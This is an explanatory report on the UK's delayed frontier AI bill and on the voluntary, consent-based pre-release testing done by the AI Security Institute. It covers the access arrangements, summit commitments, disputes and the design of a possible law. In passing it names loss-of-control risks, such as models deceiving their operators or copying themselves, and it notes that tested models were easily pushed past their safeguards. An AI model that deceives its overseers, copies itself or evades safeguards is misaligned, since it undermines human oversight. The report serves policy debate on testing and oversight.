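# The UK's delayed frontier AI bill and the legal basis for AI Security Institute testing

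## What the Institute does and what a legal basis would change

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, often before their developers release them to the public. On 4 December 2026 it still did this only with the developers' consent, as it had since November 2023. Labour promised in 2024 to bind the developers of the most powerful models by law, but its government had not published a bill. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluation. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, named only one piece of legislation, a bill on the cyber security of essential services. A committee of MPs wanted much more, including a regulator with power over releases, as the Society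 for Computers & Law reported in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Whether consent is enough depends partly on whether developers have given it so far because they expected a law or for reasons of their own.

### A body that ministers created

Rishi Sunak's government set up the Institute without passing an Act. In April 2023 it had announced a research team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. That November it made the Taskforce a permanent institute through *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a command paper, which a minister presents to Parliament without needing a vote. Ministers promised to continue the Taskforce's annual funding for the rest of the decade, provided the Institute could show it still needed the money. They also wrote that the Institute "is not a regulator".

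Ministers can also rename, move or close a body they set up in this way. Keir Starmer's government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In July 2026 Burnham dissolved the Institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and put the Institute under a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

By its own account, the AI Security Institute receives £66 million per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff, not counting its policy, operations and strategy teams. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing power. The government announced a further £120 million in October 2026, but the Straits Times report *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* does not give a period for that money, so it cannot simply be added to the yearly figure. A month later the Associated Press, in *UK's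 Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), put the budget of the Institute's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British one, which is consistent with the £66 million figure.

### One test, from agreement to release

The Institute tests models before release when their developers agree to it. Kanishka Narayan (2025), then a junior technology minister, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence: Testing* that the Institute works "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers". A developer can end the arrangement without breaking any law, and outsiders may never learn that it has done so or that it has withheld a model from testing. In January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the Institute their latest models before release. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government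 gives no running commentary on such matters, for commercial and security reasons, but that the Institute aims to publish results where it can.

The two sides then have to agree on what access the testers will get. The simplest arrangement is the ordinary interface, where testers type prompts and read replies much as a customer would. This is good enough for attacking the safeguards but poor for measuring ability, because when a model refuses to discuss a pathogen, testers learn little about what it could tell someone who got past the refusal. To let testers measure ability, a developer can supply a "helpful-only" version, from which it has removed some of the guardrails.

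OpenAI gave the Institute versions of this kind in 2025, for work on biological misuse. It also provided unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy guidance on the subject, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor its systems for dangerous use, and it switched off certain mitigations for the testers. OpenAI could do all of this without handing over model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. With the weights, testers could run and alter a model on their own computers, but the developer would have to trust a government with the file that a competitor or a hostile state would most like to steal.

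Time matters about as much as access. Across the industry, some external testers have had no time before release, some less than a week, and others more than 20 working days. In a month, testers can design tests for the particular model and fix and rerun any that turn out to be broken, whereas in a few days they will mostly run tests they already have. A longer window takes more of the developer's staff time, since its staff have to support the testers throughout.

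The Institute's list of subjects has changed somewhat. In 2023 the UK government named four:

- "dual-use" capabilities, such as help with cyber crime or with biological and chemical weapons
- effects on society, including bias and discrimination
- the strength of a system's safeguards
- loss of control, which covers a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

The research areas that the Institute gave as examples in 2026 include cyber misuse, safeguards, autonomy and the manipulation of people's views, but not bias. An early paper from the Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, described methods that go well beyond asking a model questions. They include studies of how much a model adds to what a bad actor could already do, and tests of AI agents, in which a model uses tools such as a web browser to carry out longer plans with little supervision. Some of this work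 draws on secret knowledge about weapons and attacks, and ministers argued in 2023 that only governments can do it. A developer might want that kind of test even without the threat of a law.

The Institute discusses its test results with the developer and suggests fixes. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the findings strengthen safeguards and help companies make deployment decisions. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Safety* makes the stronger claim that the findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment". Both are the government's descriptions of its own institute, and neither implies that a developer has to accept the advice.

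The developer alone decides whether to release a model. The AI Security Institute's founding paper states that the Institute is not responsible for release decisions and that its evaluations are not pass/fail tests. A year later, the Institute still described the companies as "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models". If the testers conclude that a model would seriously help someone attack a hospital network and the developer disagrees, the Institute can press its case with the developer and warn ministers, but it cannot insist on more testing, a repair or a later launch date. Developers told the MPs' committee that they would not release unsafe models. However, the Society for Computers & Law reported that the evidence also showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

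### Three meanings of "statutory footing"

A statutory footing is a basis in an Act of Parliament. In arguments about the Institute, the phrase can mean that the Institute exists in law, that it has legal powers to demand things, or that developers have legal duties. Parliament could enact any one of these without the other two, and each would affect the test above quite differently.

**The Institute's existence and independence.** An Act could set out the Institute's purpose, who appoints its directors and how far ministers may direct them. It could also protect the Institute's budget, and abolishing the Institute would then take another Act. The bill that Labour planned in 2024 would have gone some way towards this by making AISI an arm's-length body, which works at a distance from ministers, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. AISI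 has little distance from ministers at present. For example, its directors published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on the day that Burnham asked them to.

A developer would hardly notice this change during a test, because it would still choose whether to take part, with which model and for how long. But if the Institute later had an awkward finding about a company whose investment ministers were trying to attract, they would have fewer ways to put pressure on the Institute. A promise to put the Institute on a statutory footing is not necessarily a promise of compulsory access. In its reply to a Commons committee, which the Society for Computers & Law summarised in *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government proposed a statutory footing for AISI to strengthen its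 "voluntary collaboration role" and listed binding rules for developers separately.

**Powers to demand access or information** would change how a test starts. If a developer refused access, the Institute could serve it with a legal notice, and the developer would face a penalty for ignoring it. The benefit to the Institute would depend on how the law was worded. A bare right of "access" might get it only the ordinary interface, three days before launch. To require what OpenAI provided voluntarily in 2025, an Act, or regulations under it, would have to specify versions without safeguards, internal documents and a minimum testing period.

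Even that might not reproduce the whole arrangement. OpenAI described "bespoke work" by its own staff to support the testers, and a company under compulsion could hand over only what the notice listed and do nothing more. This seems to me the best reason for caution about compulsory access, but it can be addressed by drafting the power carefully and continuing the cooperation, without giving up the power. A power to demand only information would be more modest. The Institute could ask a developer which models it was about to release and what its own tests had found, without having access to the models.

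**Duties on developers.** A duty would apply to every developer and model that the Act covers, without anyone first having to exercise a power. Parliament could require developers to have their models tested before release, to report dangerous incidents, or to keep the safety promises they have already made. According to the Tony Blair Institute, making those voluntary promises binding was the other aim of the 2024 plan. A duty to test would make testing compulsory, but the tester would not have to be AISI. The MPs' committee wants developers of designated high-risk systems to give "independent evaluators" meaningful access, and these could also include a private firm or a university team.

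Ministers have answered questions about companies' duties differently from questions about the Institute's powers. On 8 July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, answered a question about mandatory testing before release by saying that the government would bring forward AI legislation to deliver its manifesto commitment (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence: Regulation*). Ten days later, asked about statutory powers for the Institute, she wrote about the role of existing regulators (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Baroness Lloyd also pointed to existing regulators that October, when asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). These answers are too vague to establish a settled policy, but they fit a government that was readier to talk about obligations for companies than about enforcement powers for the Institute.

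Even if Parliament made the Institute independent, gave it a right of access and required every developer to submit its models, a developer could still release a model after a damning report. Blocking a release would require a further power and a standard for deciding when to use it. The Institute's evaluations measure what a model can do, but someone still has to decide, for example, how much help with a biological weapon is too much. The committee proposes that ministers decide what risks society should accept, that the Institute supply the technical evidence, and that a new, separate regulator have the power to delay or prohibit deployment.

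### How a bill becomes law

A government bill often starts as a promise in an election manifesto. The promise has no legal force, but by convention the House of Lords does not vote down a bill that carries one out. The King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament, then lists the bills that ministers plan for the session. The speech of November 2023 did not include an AI bill. When MPs asked Michelle Donelan, Sunak's technology secretary, whether to expect one, she said no and referred them to the speech as the plan for the session, according to the UK Parliament transcript. The list is not binding, and a government can drop a bill that is on it or introduce one that is not.

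Before introducing a bill, ministers may hold a public consultation, and they sometimes publish a draft for a parliamentary committee to examine. Both steps are optional and take months. The Commons and the Lords then each debate the bill's principle, examine its text clause by clause and vote on amendments. They must agree on the same wording before the King gives his assent. A bill that is unfinished at the end of the session normally lapses unless Parliament agrees to carry it over. An Act may also let ministers decide when its duties take effect, so a developer could be free of them for some time after the law has passed.

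An MP or peer who is not a minister can introduce a private member's bill, which goes through the same stages with far less time. The government controls most of the Commons timetable and leaves these bills a small number of Fridays, when a few determined opponents can block a bill by talking until time runs out. Few become law without government support. MPs and peers can also try to amend a government bill already going through Parliament, as peers tried to do for AISI in autumn 2026 with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

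## Voluntary access and the first promises of a law, November 2023 to July 2024

The companies offered early access before the Institute existed. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak told London Tech Week that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would let British researchers see new models early for safety research, according to the New Statesman's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* (2023). The government had no plan to bind the companies at the time; its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation relied on existing regulators and proposed no new duties for model developers.

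### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley Park

Sunak widened the offer at the AI Safety Summit, which he hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit's Bletchley Declaration is an agreement about the risks of frontier AI between the European Union and 28 countries, including China. The testing arrangement is in a separate document, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). This is a "chair's statement", in which the British hosts recorded the outcome of a smaller session on the second day.

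Ten countries and the EU took part in that session: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the UK. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China did not take part. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a week later that the organisers had always meant this session for "like-minded" countries, because Chinese and western developers do not serve each other's markets (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

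The unsigned document records what the participants "recognised" and "acknowledged". They recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models against national security, safety and societal risks, and accepted that testing should happen before and after deployment. Governments planned to build up their own testing capacity, "depending on their circumstances", and to share results where they could do so safely. Developers accepted a responsibility to do their own safety testing. The text does not commit any company to giving the Institute a particular model.

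The participants also did not define the "next generation", except to say that it included models due for deployment in 2024. They set no minimum testing period and did not decide whether testers would get a model's weights, its ordinary interface or a version without safeguards. They agreed on no consequence for a developer that released a model without outside testing.

Governments would make sure that outsiders evaluated frontier models "developed within their countries", a phrase that was particularly awkward for Britain because most of the companies in the room were American. Britain's claim to test an American model rested on softer language, which preserved governments' responsibilities wherever a model is deployed and encouraged them to cooperate. On a strict reading, the American government had the better claim to test most of the models that the Institute wanted to see.

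British ministers and officials described the outcome in much firmer terms. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the technology department told MPs of "a joint agreement" to test models before and after release, and welcomed the companies' commitments to let the Institute test models before deployment. Clifford said nine companies had agreed to work with governments on tests for the most extreme risks before releasing their next models. He presumably counted Google and Google DeepMind as one company.

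Clifford also gave the committee a rule for the depth of access, which the published statement lacks. He said governments should, at a minimum, be able to test a model in whatever form the public will get it, and that there was agreement on this principle. A chatbot could be tested as a chatbot, but a model would need testing in full if its developer planned to publish the weights, and would need testing with retraining if customers could retrain it on their own data. He added that the Institute had access agreements with companies, which included "logging-free access" so that a developer could not use the testers' questions in a future model. He said he could not go into great detail about these agreements, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether a company that later withheld a model had broken its word.

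Like ministers, Clifford thought that companies could not test adequately for the worst threats without governments' help, and so had a reason to cooperate even without a law. But he expected competition to make them less willing. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when its chatbot had no significant rival, and he doubted that it would find this as easy again, because a model has no customers while it is held back for testing.

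### The Conservative case for waiting

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, defended the lack of a bill in the Commons on 9 November. She said a law would take about a year, while the next set of models would arrive within six months. She also argued that the government needed to understand the risks before it fixed rules in place. Hansard's official record of the debate, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), contains both arguments and her concession that "we will eventually have to legislate". The first argument is a good reason to make a voluntary arrangement straight away, but a weaker reason not to start on a law at the same time, because developers would go on releasing models after the first six months.

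Labour's Matt Rodda asked how ministers would compel a new company with advanced capabilities to join the voluntary scheme, and what would happen if an existing participant no longer wished to cooperate. Donelan replied that several regulators already covered AI and that the testing agreement was "monumental", but she did not identify a mechanism for either case. Greg Clark, a fellow Conservative and chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, reminded her that in the white paper the government had foreseen a law obliging regulators to have regard to the paper's principles, but had left it out of the King's Speech. He urged her to use the last opportunity before a general election.

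The government gave a fuller answer on 6 February 2024 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to the consultation on the white paper. Ministers now expected that every country would eventually want some mandatory rules for the most capable general-purpose models. They acknowledged that competition to release better models might give firms commercial incentives that conflicted with the public good, and that voluntary arrangements would become much harder to manage if more firms developed frontier models. A future law would apply to a small number of developers, and ministers suggested selecting them by the computing power they used in training and their models' scores on tests of risky capabilities. The duties might cover transparency about training data, risk management and corporate governance.

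The government attached several conditions to such a law. Ministers would consider binding measures only if they concluded that:

- existing mitigations were no longer adequate
- they had found targeted measures that would reduce the risks
- they could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks
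- the new rules would reduce risk significantly without unduly harming innovation and competition

The condition about voluntary measures gave developers a reason to cooperate, since a company that refused access would supply evidence for a law. But the threat of legislation was weak. One company's refusal would not have been enough unless the other conditions were also met, and ministers themselves would have judged whether each condition was met. They set no date or measurable trigger, and promised only an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of 2024.

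The voluntary approach did succeed in getting frontier companies to publish their safety policies. Before the summit, Donelan wrote to Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asking them to do so, and all seven did. However, publishing a policy is a much smaller burden for a company than delaying a product while government testers examine it.

### Labour's alternative

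Rodda had told the Commons in November that Labour wanted binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. On 4 February 2024, two days before the government's response, Peter Kyle, the shadow technology secretary, told the BBC that Labour would replace the voluntary code with a statutory one. Companies would have to release all their test data and tell the government what they were testing for. They would also have to notify it when they planned to build systems above a certain level of capability, and carry out safety tests with independent oversight.

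Most of this was a duty to hand over information, which a developer could have met without giving the Institute access to a model. "Independent oversight" might have required more, depending on whether the overseer could run tests or only check the company's work.

Labour was far ahead in the opinion polls that winter and an election was at most a year away, so developers had good reason to take Kyle's promise seriously. If the prospect of a law was enough to secure access, its effect should have begun to show in the spring of 2024.

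### The access dispute of spring 2024

On 17 April, Clark asked Donelan whether the Institute had been able to examine the new models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had made the changes it requested. According to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), she replied that the Institute was testing models before and after deployment, but that she could not name them because the information was commercially sensitive. She said the government expected "relevant action" where testers found risks, but did not say whether any developer had changed a model.

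Later that month the news outlet Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to open their models for testing before release had yet to do so, according to the summary in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Politico named the three as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The exception was Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

The clearest case was Anthropic, which released Claude 3, then among the most capable models available to the public, without first giving the Institute a period to test it. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. His practical objection had some merit, since the Institute was less than six months old and neither side had an established way to fit government tests into a release schedule. But the Bletchley participants had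 described building a testing process in time for the 2024 models as the Institute's "first milestone", so they had foreseen the difficulty.

The published statement is too loose to establish whether any company broke a promise. A company could argue that a particular release did not belong to the "next generation", or that it had promised only to collaborate. But if Clifford was right that the companies had agreed to testing before their next models came out, the release of Claude 3 is hard to reconcile with that agreement.

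Computer Weekly asked the technology department in May whether the voluntary commitments were enough, given the reported problems with access, and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson praised the new agreements reached in Seoul that week and did not address the access problems.

The Institute's own publications that month did not settle the question either. It released test results for five large language models, identified only by colour. Some could answer expert-level questions in chemistry and biology, and all five were highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get round their safeguards. But these models were already in public use, so the results are not evidence of access before release. The Institute had also made its testing software, Inspect, free for others to use, as a minister told UK Parliament. This was evidence of growing technical ability, which a developer might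 value in a tester, but not of access to unreleased models.

In a ministerial statement on 23 May, recorded in Hansard's *AI Seoul Summit*, the government said the Institute had conducted "its first pre-deployment testing" for potentially harmful capabilities. This is compatible with Politico's report, because one developer had reportedly given access already and others might have done so since. The two accounts suggest that early access had begun by late May but was far from the general practice that ministers had described in November.

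Clark's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee sought a fuller answer in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published on 28 May. The committee asked the government to list the models that the Institute had tested before deployment, summarise the findings and report any changes that developers had made or declined to make. It also asked which models the Institute had failed to obtain. If a developer had refused access, the government was to name that developer and give the reasons for the refusal, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

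The committee treated the press reports as unproven, but its proposal would have put some pressure on developers without a new law, because a company might prefer a month of testing to being publicly listed as having refused. Sunak had by then called an election for 4 July, so the request passed to the next government. The government's response did not appear until 10 January 2025 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2025).

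Developers had withheld models during months when a Labour government, and with it a law, looked likely, which suggests that the prospect of legislation was not enough to secure access. This does not show that it had no effect, because companies may have been preparing for access they gave later, and Labour had so far talked more about test data than about handing over models.

### What the Seoul commitments added

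The Seoul summit, on 21 and 22 May, was the next chance to tighten the Bletchley language. The British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The 16 also included the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. More companies joined later.

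These commitments were more definite than the Bletchley statement about what a company should do itself. Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable. If a company could not keep the risk below its threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. The full text is in AGORA's unofficial copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

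The companies promised much less on outside testing. They affirmed a commitment to "internal and external red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but the external testers did not have to come from a government. Their risk assessments should consider, "as appropriate", the results of evaluations by outsiders such as independent testers, their "home governments" or other bodies that those governments thought suitable. The companies also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments took part in assessing their models, which a company could do by saying that no government took part.

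The companies defined a home government as that of the country where they have their headquarters. None of the original 16 had its headquarters in the UK, and even Google DeepMind belonged to an American signatory. The Institute therefore had no standing of its own with any of them under the Seoul text. It might still qualify as an independent tester, or as a body that another government considered suitable. Although the British government co-hosted the summit, it did not secure a commitment to pre-deployment access for its own institute.

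Ten countries and the EU acknowledged the Bletchley testing statement in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), but the Seoul statement added no duty for developers. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, welcomed the companies' commitments but said in Computer Weekly that regulation would have to accompany them.

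### The manifesto pledge

Labour made that regulation an election promise on 13 June 2024. Its manifesto, *Change*, committed the party to "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the same sentence, the party promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes.

This was a pledge to put duties on developers. It did not promise the Institute a statutory footing or a right to test models before release, and it no longer included Kyle's demand for test data. Labour won the election on 4 July with a mandate to bind a few companies by law, but it had not told voters what the law would require.

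## The short bill that was planned, July 2024 to January 2025

Labour had its first chance to announce a bill on 17 July 2024, thirteen days after the election, when King Charles read out the new government's programme. In one sentence on frontier AI, he said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. In the official text, the UK Government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), most of the promises are followed by the name of a bill in square brackets. The Football Governance Bill follows the sentence about a football regulator, for example, but no bill is named after the sentence about AI. The wording on AI is also weaker, because the government committed to introducing a football bill but only to seeking appropriate legislation on AI.

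The programme contained more than 35 bills, but the government "stopped short of proposing any specific laws" on AI, according to Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024). Just before the speech, the press had speculated that it would include an AI bill, the law firm Osborne Clarke noted. The government's briefing notes gave no further detail. Allnutt, Given and colleagues (2024), lawyers at the firm DAC Beachcroft, found the words "artificial intelligence" only twice in 104 pages, once in the prime minister's introduction and once in the sentence from the King's speech.

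Lack of time does not fully explain the omission. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, later told peers that he had received a classified briefing on cyber security on his first day in office. Within a couple of days he had asked the Leader of the House for an extra bill on the subject, which became the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Ministers could therefore add a bill at very short notice when they knew what it should do. On AI, they had promised in their manifesto to impose binding rules on a few companies, but apparently had not agreed what those companies would have to do.

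For a while it was unclear whether the bill would cover only safety. At Labour's conference in September, the AI minister, Feryal Clark, hinted that legislation would also clarify the use of copyrighted material, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). That would have brought publishers and musicians into an argument that had so far concerned a few AI companies. Kyle left copyright out when he described the bill to Parliament in November and December.

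### What Kyle promised that autumn

On 5 November Kyle told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that he would introduce legislation to "do two things". It would put the "voluntary code" on a statutory footing, with "a compulsion for pre-release of the models for testing", and turn the Institute into an arm's-length body (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). He said the Institute needed some independence and a long-term future because safety was so important.

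He repeated both promises the next day at the Financial Times' Future of AI summit. The newspaper's report, excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, quotes him as saying the voluntary agreement on testing was "working, it's a good code". The bill would make such agreements with leading developers legally binding. As an arm's-length body, the Institute would have "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens".

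Press reports differed on when Kyle would present the bill. The Financial Times wrote that the law would come in the next year and that Kyle would present it in the current parliament, which could run until 2029. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported that he would present it in the current parliamentary session, a much shorter period. Both accounts pointed to legislation in 2025, but a minister who wanted more time could have relied on the later deadline.

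Kyle gave his fullest description of the bill to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 December. He said three times in one answer that he would not change the existing arrangement or disturb the level of regulation that companies had accepted. He added that he was saying so because the industry might be listening. *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024) then reported in the trade press that developers would not face tougher conditions on testing.

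These promises changed what a developer could gain by cooperating. Under the Conservatives' conditions for a law, a company could hope to prevent one by giving the Institute access. Kyle praised the voluntary system but proposed to legislate anyway, arguing that nobody could defend leaving such a powerful technology to a voluntary code. Cooperating would therefore no longer prevent a law. It might still have helped a company prepare for the law or influence its terms, but Kyle had also assured companies that the terms would be mild.

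### The bill as ministers described it

The government never published the bill's text or the consultation it promised. The outline below separates what ministers said, what their statements seem to imply, and what others reported.

| Part of the bill | Likely content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | The "handful" developing the most powerful models | Stated: Feryal Clark, January 2025 |
| Models | Frontier AI, leaving other AI to existing regulators | Stated: Kyle, December 2024 |
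| Method of identifying those models | Undecided; ministers planned to consult on it | Reported: lawyers' summaries, January 2025 |
| Testing | A duty to hand over models before release | Stated: Kyle, November 2024 |
| Depth and length of access | About what developers already gave | Inferred from Kyle's promise not to toughen the arrangement |
| The Institute | An arm's-length body with objectives set in statute | Stated: Kyle, November and December 2024 |
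| Penalties | Some penalty for refusing to hand over a model | Inferred from the word "compulsion" |
| Power to stop a release | None | Inferred from Kyle's silence when a peer asked about it |
| Copyright | Rules on the use of copyrighted material | Reported: Taylor Wessing; absent from Kyle's later accounts |
| Date | Introduction in 2025 | Reported: Tech Monitor |

The duty to hand over models is the most important item, and it is hard to reconcile with Kyle's promise to change nothing. He told peers that all the American frontier developers and Google DeepMind had signed up to a voluntary code, but there was no single code. His department later corrected the record of his December evidence, replacing "the voluntary code" with the voluntary commitments agreed at the AI Safety Summits.

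The Bletchley and Seoul commitments did not entitle the Institute to access any model, so if Parliament had copied them into law word for word, developers could have complied without giving the Institute any access. A law requiring developers to submit models would have gone further than the published commitments, despite what Kyle told the industry. He may have been thinking of the Institute's confidential access agreements with companies, in which case the law might have been no stricter than existing practice.

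Kyle also told peers that testing would be "by the relevant safety institute", but did not say that this would always be the British one. Most of the models were American, and the United States had its own institute. In September 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, proposed that Britain need not repeat safety tests already done by another country that had signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. This would have spared companies duplicate work and reduced the number of governments handling their secrets. It might also have left AISI with few models to test under its own powers.

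Ministers were clearer about AISI's status. Kyle told MPs that he wanted a body that would not get drawn into "the rough and tumble of politics", and that no minister, including him, could play games with. Without legislation, AISI risked repeating the recent experience of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which an earlier government had intended to make independent but never did. The Tony Blair Institute judged that the centre had been less effective as a result. It also wanted the new statute to let AISI share information with other regulators and the public, within limits that protected trade secrets. Without such a provision, even an independent AISI might have been unable to tell a health regulator about a fault in a model that hospitals were using.

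On 10 January 2025 the government told the Commons committee that it would shortly publish its legislative proposals for consultation, the Society for Computers & Law reported. The consultation would cover how the law should capture the most powerful models, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), so six months after the King's Speech ministers had still not publicly settled who the law would apply to.

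Five days later, Feryal Clark told an MP in a written answer that the proposals would "build on" the summit commitments and put the Institute on a "permanent footing". Both phrases are looser than Kyle's, because a law that builds on the commitments could be stricter than they were, and a body can be permanent without being independent of ministers.

### Deciding which models the law covers

Kyle told MPs that the bill concerned "frontier AI, not general-purpose AI". He probably meant to exclude ordinary uses of AI in hospitals and offices, but the distinction would not have worked as a legal definition because frontier models are general-purpose. Another problem is that a model at the frontier in January may be unremarkable by December, while a developer planning a large investment needs to know in advance whether the law will apply.

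Governments elsewhere had used a more definite test, the amount of computation used to train a model. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations, and President Biden's executive order on AI used 10^26, ten times as many.

The choice between those two thresholds would have determined whether a British law covered GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 x 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, and that xAI used about 4.6 x 10^26 to train Grok-3, which it released in February 2025. On those estimates, both models exceed the European threshold of 10^25 operations, but only Grok-3 exceeds the American threshold of 10^26.

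In less than two years, the computation used to train a leading model had grown about 23-fold. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered GPT-4, but as computing became cheaper it would also have covered more and more developers well behind the leaders, and the government had promised to bind only a handful. A threshold of 10^26 would have suited the leading models of 2025 better, though ministers would have had to keep revising it too. Epoch's figures are also estimates made from outside the companies. If its figure for GPT-4 were more than twice the true one, the model would fall below even the lower threshold. The law would therefore have had to make developers disclose their own figures.

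A count of training operations can also miss improvements that take little extra training. Suppose a developer builds a model with 7 x 10^25 operations, below a threshold of 10^26. It then uses another 10^25 operations to train the model on difficult programming problems, rewarding correct solutions. The total rises by about 14 per cent, to 8 x 10^25, and is still below the threshold. But the model may have become far better at finding weaknesses in software. A law that counted only the initial training would leave out the extra operations.

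The developer can also let the model do more computation each time someone uses it. A model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) needs very roughly 800 billion operations to produce each token, or fragment of text. A short answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 4 x 10^14 operations. If the model first writes out 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 100 times as much computation and may solve problems that it would otherwise get wrong. None of this adds to its training total. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that worked this way, in September 2024, while officials were preparing the bill. The training-only threshold that Britain was considering was therefore becoming a worse guide to a model's ability.

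Other measures have faults too. A 2024 Californian bill, which the governor vetoed that September, set a training cost threshold of $100 million. That would have spared start-ups and universities, but the Tony Blair Institute pointed out that training costs may fall and that someone could build a small model for a harmful purpose. The Conservatives had suggested adding tests of risky capabilities. These measure the danger most directly, but they are circular if used alone, because someone has to test a model to find out whether its developer must submit it for testing.

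The Tony Blair Institute recommended combining several measures, updating them over time, and leaving them out of the Act so that ministers or expert bodies could set them later. This is probably the only workable approach for a technology that changes so fast. But it would have weakened democratic control, because MPs would have voted on the bill without knowing whom it would bind. Companies would also have had a strong reason to lobby the officials who set the threshold after the vote.

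### Tester or regulator

The Tony Blair Institute also made the fullest case in 2024 against turning AISI into a regulator, in a paper whose six authors included academics from Oxford and Cambridge. Staff from four companies contributed: Jack Clark of Anthropic, Rebecca Stimson of Meta, Owen Larter of Microsoft and Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to developers. According to a note in the paper, contributing did not mean endorsing every point, but Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft could expect such a bill to affect them and had an interest in what powers their tester, AISI, would have. In the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the paper, Clark asked for flexible legislation and said AISI should "push forward the science of AI safety".

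The central argument was that regulatory powers would damage the Institute's relationship with developers. The Institute did useful work because developers trusted it and it had technical expertise. A company may tell a scientific partner about a weakness that it would discuss with a regulator only through its lawyers. The authors suggested the National Data Guardian as a model. This official is independent of the health department by statute and gives guidance on the use of patients' data, while the Information Commissioner's Office has the enforcement powers.

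The paper gave two further reasons for caution. First, there was no agreement yet on how to test for the worst risks or what a safe result looked like, so a regulator would have had few established standards to enforce. Second, it said AISI should concentrate on developing those standards and need not carry out every required test itself. Companies would be responsible for showing that their models were safe, perhaps by paying private testers. This would have given AISI a smaller role than Kyle's plan, which was to compel developers to submit models to a government institute.

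The paper warned that companies in other industries often ignore voluntary codes when nobody monitors or enforces them, and it called for the bill to include some penalties. These could be fines or criminal penalties, delays to a model's wide release, or loss of access to government contracts or British resources such as UK Biobank, a large store of health data. Under its proposal, AISI would report publicly on whether companies complied. Existing regulators would do most of the enforcing, but until the government had settled their responsibilities, ministers could impose penalties using evidence from AISI.

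This arrangement weakens the argument about trust. If AISI's findings can lead a minister to fine a company, the company has reason to be guarded with AISI even though AISI doesn't impose the fine. Separating testing from enforcement would still have some value, because a minister or regulator could hear the company's side and reject a mistaken finding, but it could not keep AISI's relationship with companies as it was in 2024. Giving ministers the power to impose penalties is also hard to reconcile with Kyle's aim of keeping the Institute's work out of politics, and the paper warned of that danger.

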